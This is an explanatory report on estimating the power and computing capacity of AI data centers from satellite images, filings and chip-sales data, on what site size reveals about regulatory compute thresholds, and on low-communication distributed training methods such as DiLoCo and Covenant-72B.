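At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their calculation gave 1.5 gigawatts. A cooling tower evaporates water, so it can remove far more heat than dry equipment of similar size. The analysts noticed the error because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error of 40 percent would have looked plausible and might still be in the database.

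The best protection against errors in an estimate is a second source. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* drew on SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The S-1 described three batches of chips whose servers used a total of about 830 megawatts. Multiplying this by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 946 megawatts. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the gas turbines were about 850 and 900 megawatts, so the three methods agreed to within 12 percent.

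The filing also helped clarify what SpaceX meant by "GB200", which can refer to a single Blackwell chip or a module containing two. Choosing the wrong meaning would make a chip count wrong by a factor of two. SpaceX reported 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor. The servers at Abilene use about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so SpaceX was almost certainly counting single chips.

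### The largest sites in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the database had 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI listed these as the largest:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
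| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These five have 28 percent of the recorded power. Abilene ranks second by compute only if two buildings are counted, and the analysts guessed their opening date. Without them, Abilene would have 764,000 H100e and rank fifth.

Three days earlier, Epoch AI had still ranked New Carlisle first by power and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, a figure unchanged since June. The analysts then raised it by 300 megawatts in one step, though SpaceXAI presumably took longer than three days to install those servers. A figure in the database can therefore be months behind the site, and anyone quoting a ranking should give its date.

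According to Epoch AI, the largest known site in August 2024 was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for computing capacity has since doubled every seven months and the record for IT power every ten.

This growth may pause. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicts that no site will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028 and New Carlisle to reach 1,925.

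Such forecasts have tended to be a little early. When the database opened, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass one gigawatt of total facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which uses its own satellite analysis, dates New Carlisle's first gigawatt to March. Colossus 2 reached that level between April and June, and Abilene in November at the earliest. All three were roughly two to four months late, a small error for someone planning a year or two ahead. The size forecast for Colossus 2, 1.4 million H100e during 2026, was nearly right.

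### Chip sales and the coverage estimate

To know how much of the world's computing capacity the database covers, one needs a figure for the whole world. No survey of buildings can supply it, so Epoch AI uses an estimate of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold:

Coverage = H100e at the listed sites ÷ H100e of all chips sold

Coverage was about 15 percent at launch and 44 percent, across 86 sites, on 16 September 2026. On 3 December it was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

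Across that interval, the capacity missing from the database could be anywhere from about a quarter of what it lists, if the database covers 79 percent of the total, to more than twice what it lists, if it covers 30 percent.

Errors at individual sites can't explain much of this. If the sites were equally large and the errors in their power estimates were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would be off by only about 5 percent. The rest has to come from the estimate of sales and from assumptions that affect many sites in the same direction, such as the overhead factors or the inferred chips.

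Chip makers seldom say how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates sales for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. For Nvidia and AMD, it starts from reported revenue, splits it among the chip types and divides each share by an assumed price. If the assumed price is 10 percent too high, the estimated number of chips is about 9 percent too low.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that the analysts' code had used higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended, which lowered the chip count. Fixing this raised the estimate for H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed. The analysts then raised their price assumptions slightly and ended up with almost the same total as before. They could make this correction because of Nvidia's disclosure, but most other chips have no such disclosure. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium.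 The large Trainium data centers set a minimum for the number of chips, but beyond that the analysts have only indirect evidence.

The total also changes quickly. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the first release of the sales data. By April, Epoch AI was using about 20 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025. Chips sold in the last months of that year presumably account for some of the difference.

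Companies are adding capacity quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity was two million H100e, more than all of Colossus 2. Many of those chips were probably not yet installed when the quarter ended, so coverage depends on how long one assumes installation takes.

Some chips counted in the sales total never reach a site that analysts can identify. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason to hide them.

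### What the database leaves out

Most of the compute missing from Epoch AI's database is probably in older and smaller buildings, so coverage of 46 percent doesn't mean that half of the world's giant sites are missing. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it generally includes only sites that will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. Smaller sites are harder to find, and there are many of them.

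Most of the listed sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites in other countries to balance the collection, but these are harder to find. Many governments don't put permits online, and without permits the analysts know little about a building before it goes up. Visual clues also vary by country. Substations are often inside rectangular buildings in China, and they may also be indoors in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates.

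Some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data center has no fans visible from above, so the cooling model doesn't work on it, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. This is a serious gap for now because Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, but Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

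### Horinger

The method's hardest published test so far is probably Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the subject of an Epoch AI report published on 6 November 2026. Huawei had announced the site, so the analysts didn't have to find it, but they had no official figure for its computing capacity and no American-style permits to consult.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites coloured smudges in satellite images as evidence that three buildings were running by August 2026. A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves smudges in the image. The report also cites water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked in front. For a fourth building, the analysts found a local government notice about its completion and added three months to allow for installing servers.

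Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the report, puts the four buildings' cooling capacity at 286 megawatts. The analysts compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). The three figures are close enough to make the power estimate credible.

The chip estimate is more speculative. Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's sales that the three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e. It also assumed that Huawei had filled only 76 percent of the racks, a rate reported for the wider Horinger district. If every rack were full, the total would be nearly 107,000 H100e.

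Epoch AI put the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at 7 percent of that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. After the November update to Colossus 2, the figure is about 5.5 percent. Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power, about 14 percent of Colossus 2's, so much of the gap comes from the chips. Horinger delivers about 40 percent as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. An official who looked only at power would have overestimated Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of about two and a half.

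We can safely conclude that Horinger is far smaller than the leading American sites, since no plausible error about its chips or racks would account for a factor of 18. Comparisons with other Chinese sites are much less certain. Xataka reports that Huawei's campus in Wuhu may reach 151,000 H100e in December 2027, and Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 a couple of months later, but these estimates are too close to show which site will be larger.

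### Paid trackers and the Federation's case studies

SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose leaked GPT-4 figures appeared earlier, also has a data center model that uses satellite images, which it sells to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes its method and links to the calculations behind its estimates for individual sites. This matters to a regulator who may have to explain in public where a number came from.

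The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that has long used satellite images to study nuclear facilities, worked with free or publicly available pictures and asked what they add to a company's own statements. (The study's author had contributed to Epoch AI's database, so it isn't an independent check on it.)

The first case was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed workers hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025 but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

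The second case was the first Colossus site in Memphis. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, although, according to the Federation, xAI had been offered permits for 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The study also estimated the capacity of a new substation at about 150 megawatts by comparing its size with that of a neighbouring one, and the local utility's announcements confirmed the estimate.

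The Federation of American Scientists concludes from these cases that images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or observing finished ones. A building site changes every month, but a working data center looks the same whether its chips are busy or idle, apart from a few vehicles. Huawei's fans are a partial exception, but they only show that something inside is producing heat.

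Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, lead author on *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, argued in late 2024 that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type and the power they actually consume. They were right about the number and type of chips, which Epoch AI gets from sales data and company disclosures. Where it has neither, its H100e figures are weak. Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about power capacity, at least for sites with visible cooling, but actual consumption still can't be determined from images.

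### Whether a gigawatt site can stay secret

A site with a gigawatt of total power uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, and Epoch AI argues that the chillers needed to keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating are hard to hide. In September 2025 Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of servers. At that rate a gigawatt of servers would need about 600. Sites in the first version of the database took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. During that time anyone can buy satellite images of the site, and thousands of builders, suppliers and neighbours know it exists.

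Data centers have proved hard to keep secret in China too. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab that may begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hadn't announced the site, but Bloomberg learned of it from people familiar with the project, more than a year before any chips were due to run there.

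The database contains only sites that somebody found, so it can't show how many others escaped notice. The sales data can't settle this either, because a hidden gigawatt site with current Nvidia chips would hold about a million H100 equivalents, and the uncertainty in the world total is many times larger. The argument that such a site would be noticed therefore depends on common sense about construction and on the absence of any known counterexample. That seems enough for a gigawatt site in a country with a free press, but it is somewhat less convincing for a state that controls its press and is willing to pay for indoor cooling.

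A more practical limit is that developers can train a model covered by the law with far less than a gigawatt. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, a 100-megawatt site, around the minimum size for inclusion in the database, would have about 124,000 H100e. Using them all for one training run, at 40 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours and California and New York's threshold of 10²⁶ in 12 days. A cluster that meets the threshold in Order 14110, counted in 8-bit operations, would now need about 41 megawatts, and an operator could put it in an existing building in a city. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such sites may lack the features analysts look for.

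## What the size of a site does not reveal about the models trained there

Even with a perfect list of the world's AI data centers and the exact number of chips at each one, a regulator couldn't work out which models had crossed a legal threshold. The largest sites can train a model past the thresholds within hours or days, and a cluster far too small to be in Epoch AI's database can do it within a few months, so a site's size rules out very little. Outsiders also seldom know who is using the chips at a site, or for what.

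### From a site to a threshold

To see what a site could train, start with these assumptions:

- Every chip at the site works on the same training run.
- The run lasts 90 days without interruption.
- The chips achieve 30 percent of their peak speed.
- That peak is the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
- A site rated at a given number of H100e performs like that number of H100s.

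Until late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e. So its speed in training would be:

1,112,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 = 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that adds up to 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times the estimate for Grok 4. A training run using all of Colossus 2 would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours and the California and New York threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days. With the newer figure of 1,475,000 H100e, the 90-day total would be 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

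Some of these assumptions are generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines models from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and treats only one of the models as trained with 8-bit numbers. It assumes 16-bit numbers for the others, which halves the peak speed. It also assumes that reinforcement learning achieves only 5 to 20 percent utilisation, because the chips spend much of that time generating answers. Its appendix gives an even lower range, 1 to 10 percent. Even with 16-bit numbers and 10 percent utilisation, Colossus 2 would need only about 25 hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

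The same equation gives the smallest cluster that could reach a threshold in 90 days. The power figures below use 1,453 watts of IT power per H100, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This value includes each chip's share of the power used by other computing equipment.

| Threshold | H100s needed, 8-bit | IT power | H100s needed, 16-bit | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,170 | 3.1 megawatts | 4,330 | 6.3 megawatts |
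| 10²⁶ FLOP | 21,700 | 31 megawatts | 43,300 | 63 megawatts |

All four clusters draw less than the roughly 100 megawatts that a site generally needs to be included in Epoch AI's database. Newer chips need even less power. About 860 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, drawing 1.8 megawatts, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, enough for more than 9,000 clusters the size of the smallest in the table.

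Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, using nearly four times the EU's compute threshold. Those chips would draw about 23 megawatts at Epoch AI's figure for power per chip. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train its most advanced models there. But the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Assuming that the run used the whole cluster would have overstated its chip count about threefold.

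Site data combined with evidence about the training run gives only a rough estimate of the compute used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI linked the model to a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and used satellite images and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilisation, the two low figures give 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the two high ones give 4.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is below both. GPT-4.5 was almost certainly above the EU's threshold, but these figures don't establish whether it passed 10²⁶.

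### Owners, tenants and unnamed customers

A data center's owner often isn't the company that uses it. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user of Amazon's New Carlisle site, because news reports widely describe Amazon as having built it for Anthropic. Epoch AI has weaker evidence for a Mississippi site with about 200,000 H100e, relying on at least one industry analyst's claim that Amazon has allocated it to Anthropic.

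xAI built Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 for its own Grok models. SpaceX then bought xAI, which became SpaceXAI, and in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of delays in the links and mismatched chips.

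The deal covers about 325,000 chips across both sites, according to SpaceX's prospectus as reported in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, so roughly 95,000 would be at Colossus 2. If those are GB200s, they amount to about 240,000 H100e, more than a fifth of that site's listed capacity at the time. SpaceX also planned to train Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and told investors it would have to balance its own needs against its customer's.

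A site's tenants can change much faster than its buildings. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October, and a start-up called Reflection AI signed a smaller contract. Anthropic has since expanded its deal from $1.25 billion a month to an expected $3.1 billion or so a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. At the original price per chip, that would rent about 800,000 chips. But the price and the mix of chips may well have changed, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't give its capacity in gigawatts.

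The public knows this much largely because both companies have made filings for American investors, but SpaceX didn't file the contracts themselves. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX justified this by citing a clause that let either side leave on 90 days' notice, and that Anthropic's October filing revealed longer terms. In its third-quarter results, SpaceX attributed 34.5 percent of its revenue to "Customer B". *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an unnamed source speaking to Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic.

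Other suppliers also withhold customers' names. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI infers that this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. The cloud company CoreWeave does not name its biggest customers in its accounts. A private developer renting from a private cloud company might not appear in any public filing, even under a label such as "Customer A".

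### Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the chips

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Users explorer on 9 September 2026 to estimate how much computing capacity developers can use, whoever owns it. It covers five American developers and omits the leading Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that this choice largely reflects which part of the industry its researchers know best.

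OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. It divides the power among those chip types, works out how many chips each share could run and converts them to H100e. It also allows a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling, which would leave less power for chips.

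As a check, the analysts repeated the estimate using OpenAI's reported cloud spending. For the end of 2025 the two results were close, at 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024 they were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

For the other developers, Epoch AI has to rely on weaker evidence:

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
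|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
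| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | The Colossus sites and company filings |

OpenAI wrote the memo about Anthropic for its own investors and had an interest in making a rival look small, so Epoch AI allows a wide range around the memo's figure of 1.4 gigawatts. The total is at least consistent with the two Amazon sites, which would have given Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e before counting the chips it rents elsewhere.

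Google and Meta use many of their chips for work such as choosing advertisements, and Google also rents chips out. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 69 percent of that capacity was running. It estimates that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used 46 percent of the running capacity. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, but DeepMind's share of each half is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI calls its estimate of how Meta divides its chips "pretty rough".

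SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because, in 2025, it was the only user of two well-documented sites. The explorer's documentation gives a slightly higher median, 635,000 H100e. Since SpaceX began taking tenants, even this estimate has needed information from contracts. All five figures are nearly a year old, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, so the ranking may well have changed.

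In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 10 to 15 percent. The five developers' combined share depends on how many of the 20 million H100e sold by then were already running. The article's main scenario assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use, which leaves about 16 million running. The five medians in the September table add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the compute running in that scenario. With a delay of two quarters, about 12 million would have been running and the share would be just over half, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

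Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI suggests that smaller language-model developers use some of it, and that much goes to recommendation systems, image generators, biology and robotics. A regulator watching only the five largest developers would miss most of the chips that could train a model over the EU's threshold.

### Serving users, experiments and final training runs

Even if a developer uses every chip at a site itself, it may use only a small part of their computing power to train the models it releases. It also uses the chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments, and it may train models that it never releases.

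Epoch AI used press reports of OpenAI's finances to estimate this division for 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. Epoch AI also estimated that roughly $500 million, or about 10 percent of the research and development compute spending, went to the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5.

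The underlying figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter were projections. OpenAI also reported $1 billion of research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it counted $2 billion. If the period was actually three years, final runs would be about 8 percent of the total.

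MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed similar figures when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later. They found that final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research and development compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent.

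All of these percentages are shares of spending. Chips usually sit idle more during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Final runs were about 7 percent of everything OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. As a rough illustration, if final runs got the same share of Colossus 2's FLOP, they would use about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is less than the estimate for Grok 4 and far below the site's maximum of 5.1 × 10²⁷.

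Anthropic's filing gives newer figures but doesn't separate final training runs from other work. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. At least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44 percent. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between users and research in 2025. An analyst therefore can't assume the same split for every developer, or even for one developer from year to year.

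A larger fleet doesn't have to mean a larger training run either, as Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests.

### Questions that site data can answer

Site data work best for questions about places, such as which countries have the most computing capacity. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. That share is so large that no plausible error in the list of sites would put another country first.

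Energy planners can also use the data without knowing anything about the models. The 96 sites that Epoch AI listed in late November had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so planners can expect steady demand of about 12 to 16 gigawatts, but they also need enough grid capacity for the peak.

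Site data give an upper limit on the compute used in a training run if the whole run takes place at one site, which can be useful for smaller sites. Huawei's data center in Horinger had an estimated 81,000 H100e in August 2026. Even at 50 percent utilisation, with every chip on one run, it could perform only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. An official could fairly safely rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP there within 90 days, but not a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 24 days at 30 percent utilisation.

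Site data can't show whether a particular model crossed a threshold. For that, a regulator needs either the chip-hours that went into the model or its size and the amount of training data. A cloud company's bills would help only if the developer kept its training on separate machines. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool for all its work, so a month's rental bill could cover a training run, thousands of experiments and millions of customer conversations. The developer would have to tell the regulator how much compute went to each.

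## Training across separate sites: what has been achieved since 2020

The number of chips at a site limits a training run only if the whole run takes place there. A large company can link several data centers with dedicated optical fibre and use them as one machine. Volunteers and small firms can pool their computers over the ordinary internet. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest calling the first distributed training and the second decentralised training, because policy debates often mix them up.

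Companies have trained some of their leading models across more than one data center but have published few details. Projects that train models over the internet publish far more, but their runs are much smaller. Covenant-72B, which its developers called the largest of its kind in March 2026, used about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

### How low-communication training works

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips with a copy of the model must exchange its proposed changes with the other groups after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, on home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. The 235,000 exchanges in a full run would take about 5,000 years.

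Low-communication training lets the copies work alone for much longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, from Google DeepMind:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps, for example 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, to measure how its copy has changed.
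4. The sites average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the result.

Average difference = sum of (starting parameters − new parameters) over all sites ÷ number of sites

The update in the last step uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. Simply averaging the copies instead worked badly. Each exchange is as large as before, but with 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data.

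Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested this mainly on a model with 150 million parameters. They trained it normally for 24,000 steps and then compared several ways of continuing:

| Method | Relative compute | Relative time | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchange at every step | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, exchange every 500 steps (DiLoCo) | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
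| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary data-parallel training with the same compute. One worker training for eight times as long did better still, so DiLoCo gave up some quality for speed. The largest model in the study had only 400 million parameters.

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce these results that included training with workers in three countries. With eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo matched the stronger baseline only at the end of training, after 88,000 steps, whereas in the original experiment it had caught up by around step 64,000.

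The main drawback is that the copies diverge. Each one adapts to its own data between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of that progress. Douillard and colleagues found that exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. Adding copies also reduces performance. Epoch AI calculates from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a single cluster, though this extrapolates very far beyond eight copies.

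### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo exchanges data rarely, but each exchange covers the whole model, so the connection is idle most of the time and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep training. According to Epoch AI, this method and a compact 4-bit format for the updates together reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data-parallel training.

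All the sites still had to keep pace with one another, so one broken machine could stop them all. Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removes that requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. It then sends the combined fragment back. A failed site drops out and rejoins later.

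The researchers tested this by simulating hardware failures while training a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They set the failure rate to match 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight groups of chips, 88 percent of the available chip time went to useful training. The figure for ordinary training was 58 percent, even when it could drop the failed chips and continue. The two models' average scores on text benchmarks were 69.8 and 69.7.

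A second test mixed two generations of Google's TPUs running at different speeds. When the central program waited for all eight groups, useful chip time fell to 84 percent. When it didn't wait, useful time rose to 100 percent, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With a short waiting period, useful time was still 100 percent and the score was 37.0.

These results are good, but the models were small. The failure test used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter model that matched its conventionally trained counterpart, although on far fewer tokens. They report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If that continues, drift may matter less for a large model split among a few sites than the earlier results suggest.

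*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. The announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't calculate the compute. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described this as research.

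### Bandwidth and memory for a 72-billion-parameter model

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a related method to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Participants exchanged updates after every 20 minutes of training, or 30 steps of about 40 seconds each. The researchers assumed download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of at most 110.

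At four bytes per parameter, one full set of changes to this model takes up 288 gigabytes. Uploading it would take:

288 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ (110 × 10⁶ bits per second) = about 21,000 seconds, or 5.8 hours

With ordinary data-parallel training, participants would have to do this after every 40-second step. In the Covenant-72B run they sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 parameters, using 2 bits for the size of a change and 12 bits for its position:

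72 × 10⁹ ÷ 64 × 14 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 2 gigabytes

This is 146 times smaller than the full set. Participants also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data in total. They stored the changes they had left out and added most of them to the next update, so that small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of the time training. The 70-second average doesn't fit the stated connection speeds. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second would take 143 seconds, and downloading updates from 19 other participants at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. Perhaps the participants had faster connections, or the limits applied to each chip rather than to each machine. But even if every exchange had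 taken 12 minutes, the chips would have been training for more than 60 percent of the time.

Memory use is harder to reduce, because every participant in DiLoCo and its successors needs enough memory to train the entire model. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the model, its latest changes and the optimiser's records, 72 billion parameters take about 1.2 terabytes. Covenant-72B's participants therefore needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each, which rules out nearly every home computer.

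Some developers split the model itself among participants. Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, compressing the intermediate results that pass between machines by up to a hundredfold. This approach suits larger models better, because computation grows faster than communication as a model gets wider. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) train each block of a model separately. On a small text dataset, their model's prediction error was about 3 percent higher than a conventional model's, while each worker needed only a few gigabytes of memory. They did most of this work on one machine, so it is limited evidence of how the method would perform on large models.

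### Runs over the internet

The three largest runs with published model sizes and token counts compare as follows. Each FLOP figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 approved compute providers |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
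| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, open to anyone |

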